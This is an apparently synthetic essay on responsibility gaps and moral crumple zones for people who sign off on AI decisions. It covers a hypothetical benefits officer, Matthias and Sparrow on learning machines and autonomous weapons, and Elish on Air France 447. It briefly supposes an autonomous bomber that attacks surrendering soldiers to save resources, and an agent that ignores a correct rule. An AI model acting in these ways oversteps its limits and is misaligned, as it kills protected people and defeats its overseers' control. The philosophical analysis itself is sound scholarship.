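# Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones: humans who sign off on AI decisions

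## What it takes to be responsible for a decision

When software produces a decision and a person approves it, it can be hard to say who should answer for the decision if it turns out to be wrong. The literature on automation names two ways this can go badly: a *responsibility gap*, where nobody deserves the blame, and a *moral crumple zone*, where the blame falls on the wrong person. Both matter wherever an organisation relies on a *sign-off*, the act by which a named person, the *signatory*, approves a decision so that it takes effect in that person's name. Everyone else expects the signatory to answer for the decision.

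Suppose that Petra Lind works in a housing-benefit office. A computer system checks each claim against other records and drafts a decision, which Lind must sign before it goes out. One draft is a refusal because the system has counted the wages of the claimant's adult son, who lives in the flat according to the population register. The son moved out in March. The claimant wrote to say so, and his letter is in the scanned correspondence, which the system does not read. Lind sees a one-page summary, a recommendation and two buttons, and she approves the refusal. The claimant falls behind with the rent and loses the flat by autumn.

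Is Lind responsible? The word covers at least four things here, and she may be responsible in one sense and not in another.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame for a wrong because one was at fault. If Lind dismissed a warning, she is at fault. If the screen showed no sign of a problem, she still signed a wrongful refusal, but she has an excuse.

*Answerability* means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one was at fault. The claimant can ask Lind why she refused him, and she owes him a reply even if she did everything properly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say that a person in her position may justify the decision by showing that it was right, or offer an excuse by granting that it was wrong but showing that it would be unfair to blame her. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. They also hold that people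 keep their right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the machine reached its result.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that strict liability, social insurance funds, and rules that make one party pay for another's acts could all compensate people harmed by a machine. Victims might receive money in any of these ways without anyone settling who deserved blame.

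In everyday speech, "responsibilities" can also mean the *duties of an office*, such as looking at the evidence or passing on doubts about the system. Lind had these duties before anything went wrong, and they determine what she has to answer for afterwards. If they included checking the correspondence, she has to answer for the unread letter; otherwise, someone else may have to.

### Control and knowledge

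Blameworthiness is the hardest of the four to establish. On the usual philosophical account, a person deserves blame only if she was able to affect the outcome (the *control condition*) and knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow (the *knowledge condition*).

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things a person may need to be aware of: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Lind is only partly aware of each. She knows that she is approving a refusal, but not that the man she is refusing has a valid claim. She knows that refusals cost people money, but has no reason to think this one unjust. If her trainers told her to approve whatever has no red flag, she may hardly think of rejecting the refusal as an option.

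But ignorance is not always an excuse. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless until we learn that he threw away the manual unread and ignored a caution sign above the button. For Lind, the scanned correspondence plays the same role as the manual. Her ignorance is her own fault if she could have opened the correspondence with one click and office rules told her to, but not if her login gives her no access.

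The hard case is in between, where she has access but only three minutes per claim. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, think ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time. On that view, very few hurried officials would deserve blame. Opponents of this view give the example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food. Most people would blame her, even though she never thought she was doing anything wrong. The phrase "should have known" and most ordinary talk of negligence support the opponents' side, but the dispute is unresolved, and it affects whether people who must catch errors quickly can be blamed for the ones they miss.

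Computers make the knowledge condition harder to meet. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of American judges who consulted risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after its crew took it for an attacking military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's reading because they assumed that its Aegis defence system gave its crew information they themselves lacked. Someone in Lind's position could likewise read the letter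 and still assume that the system was right.

Lind has a reject button, but her control depends on what happens when she presses it. The claim might go to a supervisor who approves everything, or a few rejections a day might lead to a performance review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for harm without the means to prevent it.

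Control may not require a real alternative. *Moral Responsibility*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Harry Frankfurt's well-known counterexample, in which a man does something for his own reasons while a second man stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. The first man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Suppose that a rejection by Lind would have changed nothing. That is a fairly good excuse if she approved the refusal because she knew it, but no excuse if she read the letter and approved because she disliked the claimant. So even when a signatory could not have changed the result, one has to ask whether that is why she signed.

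### One decision, a batch, a whole system

So far Lind has signed a single decision. She has the file in front of her, or could have, and she has some chance of catching the harm when she signs.

Now suppose that Lind signs *a batch* of four hundred refusals with a single button. Batches more or less force people into *rubber-stamping*, which means approving as a matter of routine without examining the decisions. If Lind knows from past appeals that about one refusal in fifty is wrong, she can expect around eight wrongful refusals in the batch, but she has no idea which they are. If she checks twenty files at random, the chance that they include any of the eight is about one in three, and she would still have to recognise the error. She can only stop all eight by holding up the other 392 as well.

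Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be to meet the knowledge condition. Some say that John must have believed that Mary might break an arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. On the stricter view, Lind is ignorant of every wrong in the batch. On the looser view, she knows enough, because she knows that some people on the list are about to lose money that is theirs. The looser view seems better for batches, because otherwise an office could protect its staff from blame by making the lists longer.

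A year earlier, the director of Lind's agency had signed the order that brought the software into use. She has never seen the claimant's file and had no chance to catch his refusal, but she did have a chance to take precautions. She could have ordered tests, asked which documents the system reads, paid for a quick appeals route, or declined to sign. Baum and colleagues base their account on this difference between the opportunity to catch a particular harm and the earlier opportunity to guard against harms of that type. They hold that the earlier opportunity is enough to make a person answerable, even when the harm was unforeseeable. Whether she is also to blame depends on whether she handled the precautions badly.

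The director can also see patterns that Lind cannot. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, while the refusals together fall on people whose circumstances changed recently and who reported the change by letter. That pattern shows up only in the totals. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which monitors overall results and leads to redesign or retraining.

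*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that whoever chooses to activate a machine meets the control condition, however unpredictable the machine is afterwards. Its example is a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon. This is partly right, because a person who could have left the machine off did control whether it ran. But choosing to start it doesn't show that the person meets the knowledge condition. The argument also gives special weight to the last person whose choice contributed to the harm. In a benefits office that would be Lind, not the director, so the argument would single out the person with the least say.

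### Two worries about one letter

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. In the housing case, there would be a gap if the claimant was wronged but nobody, from the programmers to the director, deserved blame.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. Lind would be one here. She loses her job because her name is on the letter, while the people who bought a system that cannot read letters keep their jobs.

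Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004, arguing that people cannot predict or control learning machines well enough to be blamed for what they do. Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, and could exist even if nobody were angry, while a moral crumple zone concerns who actually gets blamed. Either can occur without the other. If the director skipped the tests to meet a deadline, she is clearly at fault and there is no gap, but Lind may still take the blame. If the agency finds no one at fault, apologises and pays compensation, there may be a gap but no crumple zone. The two problems are separate, so fixing one can cause the other. Requiring a named signatory on every decision guarantees that there will be someone to blame, but if that person lacks the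 relevant knowledge and cannot refuse, the rule only determines in advance who will be blamed unfairly.

A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can both occur in a single event. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, observe that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute a little to each outcome. Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inflated claims of reliability, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. However, one operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's constant cryptic error messages and tended to ignore them. Her contribution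 is the easiest to picture, though the machine's design partly caused it.

Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that when machines cause the harm there may be none. He cites evidence that people everywhere punish, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they punish according to desert more than deterrence. He expects them to look for someone to blame among robots, manufacturers and programmers. In an office, the person who signed off on the decision is easier to find than any of these, and her employer may have reasons to let her take the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends medicines that the patient should not take, the nurse is blamed for missing the error.

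Scapegoating is still not inevitable. Danaher's evidence concerns punishment in general rather than officials and their software, and if people do care about desert, the facts about Lind's screen should help her once they come out, though they tend to come out late. The blame she receives in the first week may look quite different after an inquiry, so it matters both who was blamed at first and who was still blamed at the end.

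### Four questions

Four questions carry over from Lind's office to real cases.

1. **Could the signatory know the decision was wrong?** This is the knowledge condition, and it turns on what the person could see, how long they had and what their training covered. Records often fail to show this. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, suggests logs of what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as of the decision itself.
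2. **Could the signatory refuse?** A reject button is weak evidence. Better evidence is what happened to people who pressed it, and whether the outcome changed.
3. **Who took the blame first?** If it was someone for whom the answers above are "no" and "no", that person was in a crumple zone, whatever happened later.
4. **Who answered in the end?** An explanation, an apology, a payment and a prison sentence are different ways of answering, and they may come from different people.

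Asking these questions about one person is not enough to establish a responsibility gap. If Lind could neither know nor refuse, the same questions still apply to the director and the order she signed, and then to the supplier. Responsibility is "not a pie", as Baum and colleagues put it, so a finding that Lind was careless would not reduce the director's responsibility.

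## Autonomous weapons and the argument that no one is responsible

Much of the debate about responsibility gaps goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, the source of the term, and Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Neither philosopher was thinking mainly of office decisions or human sign-off, but if they are right, adding a signatory attaches a name to the decision without closing the gap.

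### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias starts with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer writes an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, because she knew what she was starting. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to products whose manual is unwritten, such as candles. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer.

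With a learning machine, Matthias thinks, nobody can write the manual. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. A person has control over a machine only if she can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So neither group has control over it, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for the harm it does.

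This leaves a gap only if the machine can't be blamed, a question that Matthias sets aside and Sparrow takes up. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes his conclusion sound broader than it is. Strict liability, for example, doesn't require that anyone could have predicted the harm.

Most of the paper defends the claim about prediction. A programmer who writes every line of a program can read it back, find a mistake and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error and may keep learning after it enters service, so even the test results can go out of date. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program, and the programmer loses most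 of her remaining control.

Matthias gives the example of lifts in a ninety-floor tower that learn to cut waiting times. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, then stop doing so when it ends. Since they learn by trying things out, mistakes are part of how they work. Suppose a lift leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

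He concludes that society can either stop using machines like this or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He considers stopping unrealistic, because he thinks tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can check. Two decades later he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution, and that people had meanwhile brought more and more unpredictable AI into their lives.

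In a footnote, Matthias did consider and dismiss sign-off for a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. The "trivial solution," he writes, is to have a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He says this won't work because the system is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine.

That is a fair point about remote clinics, but it applies poorly to offices, where an employer may want both the machine and the expert because the machine lets one expert handle many more cases. The expert then has very little time for each. Matthias recognises this elsewhere in the paper, where he says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, as well as when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow.

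### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI attacks with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

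Sparrow argues that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that an army that abandons this requirement treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and what the reasons for the killing were. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody will be to blame, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody to blame. He considers three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills.

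*The programmer* is to blame if she was careless. But she may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the people who deploy it take on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

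Armies prefer to hold *the commander* responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to the weapons that existed in 2007, but not to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

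*The machine* could be responsible only if people could punish it. They could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer, and in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet that standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

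Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a gun makes his own decisions, so his commander does not control them. But the child is too young to fully understand what he is doing, so it would be wrong to punish him as an adult. The problem has little to do with reliability, since sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will be too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what they do, and unable to be responsible themselves.

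The only solution Sparrow sees is to hold the commander responsible anyway, which means sometimes punishing officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. That officer would be in what Elish later called a moral crumple zone.

Sparrow also asks whether human approval would avoid the problem. The US Army was then planning what the press called a robot army, and the project's manager assured him that a human would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow thinks approval would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because battles are getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can attack the communications link between a weapon and its operator.

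He also doubts that human approval is enough even while it is still required. Researchers were developing software that would turn a fighter pilot's radar data into icons marking each object as friend or foe. The pilot still makes the final decision, but if an icon is wrong, she is relying on a judgement she had no time to check. Lind is in much the same position with her one-page summary, so a form of the problem can arise when a person signs off on the output of quite ordinary software.

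### Does blame require prediction?

The dispute over how specific a person's foresight must be comes up again here. Whoever bought the lifts could have foreseen that learning lifts would sometimes strand people, though nobody could have foreseen that one would strand a particular executive on a particular afternoon.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies the responsibility gap, argues that knowing the risk is enough to make someone responsible for the harm. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment and could not have known that the seizure would come then, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander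 who sends out an autonomous weapon. He can't know which civilians it might kill, but he knows, or should know, that it might kill civilians.

However, knowing about a risk can't be enough to make someone responsible for the harm that follows. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who knows that tourists sometimes get mugged, takes sensible precautions, and is robbed anyway. She isn't responsible for the robbery. The parallel is imperfect, since she put only herself at risk and a criminal caused the harm. But it brings out the epilepsy example's implicit assumption that the driver was wrong to take the risk. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her it was safe to drive, most people would call the same accident bad luck.

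So blame seems to require a foreseeable kind of harm and some fault in running the risk, such as taking it for no good reason or skipping a precaution, but it does not require anyone to foresee the particular event. Matthias anticipates part of this reply in another footnote, where he says that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best, this is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that the figure doesn't settle who is to blame for the executive's lost half hour. But the buyer of the lifts needs to know it, especially if the building is a hospital.

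The cancer system is also a problem for Matthias. Its designers knew it would make mistakes, and they set it up to risk telling healthy people they had cancer rather than miss real cases. Matthias takes this as a reason not to blame them, since it was the best they could do. Even if he is right, somebody decided which kind of mistake patients would suffer, and that person can explain the decision to a patient who has had a false alarm.

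It is also doubtful that many machines are unpredictable in his sense. Matthias's lifts keep learning while in use, but many systems used in offices do not. Developers train and test them, then leave them unchanged until the next version. Such a system may be hard to explain, but an agency can measure how often it goes wrong and for whom. The failure in Lind's office was predictable, because the software never read letters.

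Two kinds of case survive these objections. In the first, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that type of harm, and the handbook chapter concedes that there may be a gap. This is most likely when a kind of machine is new and people haven't yet learned how it fails. In the second, everyone was right to take the risk and took proper care, but the harm happened anyway. Matthias gives an example that involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, he says, and society bears the loss. It is not obvious why it should matter morally whether the vehicle was also learning.

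### Philosophers who deny the gap

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that AI leaves established ways of assigning responsibility largely intact. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that Köhler's later work compares an autonomous machine to a trained animal. If a guard dog bites a visitor, people ask whether the handler trained it well and kept it under control. If she did, they call the bite an accident.

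The comparison with dog handlers covers many cases, but it works partly because people know how dogs behave and because a dog usually has one handler. A benefits system has a supplier, an agency that chose it, other agencies that provide the data, and officials like Lind, and none of them is in the handler's position. Calling the remaining cases accidents doesn't really deny the gap either, since an accident in this sense is a harm nobody deserves blame for.

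Himmelreich (2019) goes after the claim about control. He argues that defenders of the gap wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and he suggests more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. There is clearly something to this, as there is to the start-button argument. The commander has some control over whether people die, even if he can't control which people. (Other philosophers propose that commanders accept liability in advance.)

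*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also turns Sparrow's own comparison against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who gave him the weapon, so the paper suggests we could also blame the officer who sends out a robot. One possible answer is that giving a child a gun is wrong whatever he does with it. It is harder to condemn an officer who sends out a lawful, thoroughly tested weapon, which is the case Sparrow needs to address.

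Even if Himmelreich is right about commanders, his argument doesn't apply to most people who sign off on AI decisions, because most of them, like Lind, command nothing. If responsibility comes with command, it belongs to the director who brought in the software, and Lind doesn't take it on by signing.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke close the gap differently. They argue that nobody has a right to act freely in society unless they can respect the same right in others and take the blame when they violate it. A machine can do neither, so it can only act on its user's right, and the user is responsible from the start. This is fairly convincing for someone who buys a self-driving car. In an office it is less clear who the user is. Lind presses the buttons, but the agency uses the system to pursue its goals, and its director seems a better candidate than Lind.

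Daniel Tigard denies the gap for a different reason. On Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's account, he thinks the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. He has also suggested that future AI systems might "suffer the consequences" of doing harm by learning from their mistakes. Correcting a system is worthwhile because it can prevent the same error from recurring. But Lind's claimant also wants someone to tell him why he lost his flat and admit that it was wrong, which retraining the software doesn't do.

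These philosophers partly disagree about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate repeats older disputes, in particular over how much weight to give to *reactive attitudes* such as resentment and gratitude. Matthias's paper opens with two definitions. Being responsible can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, or being a fair target for resentment or praise. Gaps are fairly easy to find under the second definition, because people often have excuses. They should be rarer under the first, since somebody chose to use the machine and can usually say why.

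### Could a gap be harmless?

Some philosophers accept that AI may create responsibility gaps but deny that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. People accept that bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think people can accept such failures from AI too, provided that the technology reduces overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

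Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because bridges have settled standards of care and it is an open question whether anyone can write equally good ones for AI. A low error rate isn't enough on its own. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke point out that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame when she does commit a wrong. But their employee is at fault, whereas Simpson and Müller are talking about cases where nobody is. The better objection is that an agency could claim to have taken all reasonable care before anyone had worked out what reasonable care requires.

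Peter Königs doubts that it is clear when responsibility gaps arise or why they would matter morally. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar case by considering the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the same wrong from happening again, but if a recruitment program rejects every woman who applies, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, which can be done in other ways, such as a funeral for a dead soldier. The chapter argues only that these two purposes don't show a gap to be a tragedy, not that gaps never matter.

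Danaher, whose earlier paper warned that people would look for someone to punish, argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. Lind's agency would face such a choice if it had one flat and two homeless families with equally good claims. Officials who make these choices may carry the guilt for years, persuade themselves that the choice was easy, or pass the decision to a colleague, who then suffers instead. If a machine makes the choice and nobody is to blame, officials are spared that burden.

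This is attractive in the case of the two families. But it depends on people accepting that nobody is to blame, and Danaher's own earlier argument gives reason to doubt that they will. Officials might also present ordinary choices as tragic ones. A refusal based on an unread letter is simply a mistake, and handing it to a machine relieves the agency of a burden it ought to carry.

The main objection to all these views is that victims are still owed an explanation. A funeral honours a dead soldier, but it doesn't tell his family why he died, and Sparrow holds that they have a right to know. The family that doesn't get the flat also has a right to hear how the agency chose, even if it drew lots. It may be tolerable for nobody to deserve blame if the risk was reasonable and the victims are compensated, but it is much harder to see why that should excuse everyone from explaining what happened.

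### Four gaps, and which ones a signature could fill

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes, and that Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with only one. Signing off on an AI decision does more to close some of these gaps than others.

The culpability gap, which concerned Matthias and Sparrow, is a gap in blameworthiness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving a partly automated car, where the driver, the car maker, the software suppliers and the licensing agency may each have a good excuse. Similarly, a man might lose his flat because a benefits office used a population register that was a few months out of date, even though the supplier built what the contract asked for, the agency ran the usual tests and the official followed her instructions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can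 routinely escape blame in this way, they will take less care and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

Many apparent responsibility gaps are not real ones. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones.

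A signature can't fill a culpability gap, though it can hide one by giving people someone to blame. It can help indirectly if the agency gives Lind the time, documents and power she needs to stop a bad decision. She would then be at fault for approving one because she had the means to stop it, rather than because she signed.

A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't answer everyday questions about the reasons for a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from software the doctor doesn't understand. Similarly, a caseworker who gets a call from a claimant may only be able to say that the system recommended refusal.

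A signature could do some good here, depending on what the signatory has to do before signing. If Lind must write two sentences giving the reasons for a refusal, she has to find some reasons first, and she may discover that there aren't any. If she only clicks "approve", she will know no more afterwards than before. However, she might paste in the software's own explanation, which may have little to do with how it reached the result.

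Public officials have a further duty, called public accountability, to explain themselves to a body such as a court or a parliament that can question them, judge what they did and impose consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how software weakens this accountability. Caseworkers who dealt with citizens in person once had a good deal of discretion, but much of it has moved to the programmers who turn the law into code and the analysts who handle the data. Hardly anyone questions these people in public, and they often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why the digital welfare systems they ran for some US states had gone wrong.

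This is the gap a signature is best suited to fill, because it gives a court or a parliamentary committee someone to summon. But that person has to be able to get the answers. Lind would have only her one-page summary, and a contractor that keeps its reasons secret from the public may keep them from the signatory too. So the signatory should probably be someone like the director, who can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier agrees to open its records.

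The **active responsibility** gap concerns the duty to prevent harm, while the other three concern what happens afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't realise they have this duty from people who know they have it but lack the ability or will to act on it. A procurement manager might believe that quicker decisions are good for claimants and that wrongful refusals are a matter for the appeals team. A caseworker might know she ought to question the software but have no training in doing so and a manager who wants the queue cleared by Friday.

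A signature can help the procurement manager, because people tend to read a document more carefully if they will have to answer for it later. A signature is much less likely to help the caseworker, who needs training and a different manager. It could even make things worse if the programmers assume she will catch their errors and she assumes they have already tested for them.

### Agents that leave no single decision to sign

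All of this assumes there is a decision for someone to sign, but an *AI agent*, a system that plans and carries out many steps on its own, may not produce one. An article on AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum" around such systems, in which no one person controls every step leading to a harm, the agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for sequential human decisions. But the article also warns against blaming a failure on the system's autonomy, because this draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

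Baum and colleagues describe an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and turning down minor requests at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Approving every action would use up the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviews the overall pattern now and then, she may not notice a problem until the harm is done. She could ask a human assistant whether he understood why a confidential letter mattered, and he would have learned much of the answer from working in the profession. She can't count on this with an agent, so she has to spell out her expectations in advance.

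They propose that she write a *normative agenda* that sets out the agent's rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the agenda. In effect, she signs off on the instructions instead of each decision.

When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues look for a failure of specification, translation, compliance or inspection. Responsibility lies in a different place for each. Suppose that Lind's agency replaces its software with an agent that writes to claimants, requests documents and closes claims. The director might forget to say that the agent must take letters into account (specification). The engineers might turn her rule about letters into one that covers only e-mail (translation). The agent might ignore a correct rule (compliance). Or nobody might read the logs, which show hundreds of unopened letters (inspection).

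The compliance failure is the one most like Matthias's lift. If the director wrote a good rule and the engineers implemented and tested it properly, there may be nobody to blame when the agent ignores it. Baum and colleagues would still hold the director answerable, though they acknowledge that an agenda may give her only an illusion of control and that she may end up answering for what is partly bad luck. The claimant could still ask her why he lost his flat, but she could tell him only if the agency had kept a record of what the agent did with his letter.

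## Air France 447 and the Tempe test car: blame for the nearest human

An airline pilot on a long flight has something in common with the research leader and her AI agent. The pilot doesn't approve each thing the autopilot does, but he watches it and has to take over when it fails, sometimes within seconds. The person behind the wheel of a self-driving test car does the same. Neither of them signs anything, but the public and the law hold them responsible for the result, much as they would a signatory. Accidents in jobs like these gave Elish the idea of the moral crumple zone.

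### What the crumple zone protects

Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and leaves the human to take the blame. People go on believing that the autopilot or the reactor is sound, and conclude that its operator was at fault.

Elish says this is more than scapegoating. Scapegoating requires someone to choose whom to blame, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because of how engineers and regulators have set up the system and how journalists report its failures.

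On the design side, she points to the rules for aircraft. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, and its wording has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying. Certification also puts responsibility on the pilot. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure counts as the pilot's. Nobody certifies the software and the pilot as a pair, although accidents often arise from their interaction. Research also suggests that it is unrealistic to expect pilots to take over in this way, because people who mostly monitor a machine become less alert and lose the skills they need to take control.

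Elish's main example of press coverage is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system held too much water, when it was losing water fast. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story about the regulator's findings opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage left out most of the reasons why.

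Timing also seems to matter. The Therac-25 radiation overdoses did not become public until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

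She relies on a few famous accidents and a selection of headlines, so she can't say how often crumple zones form. She also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. A court might reach a different view from the newspapers, as one eventually did with Air France 447.

### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. As the Airbus A330 approached a storm over the Atlantic, the captain put two copilots at the controls and left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

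In an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers normally override any input that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law. Alarms sounded, and one of the copilots pulled back on his stick and the plane began to climb. Seconds later a synthetic voice called "STALL". Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down to gain speed, and there was plenty of height to do this, but the copilot kept pulling back.

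According to Elish, the wings should have been meeting the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall would begin at about 10, but the plane reached 23 degrees and eventually 41. At one point one copilot was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither knew, because the sticks give no physical feedback about what the other pilot is doing. The stall warning also became misleading. At 41 degrees the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever one of the pilots did so, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed.

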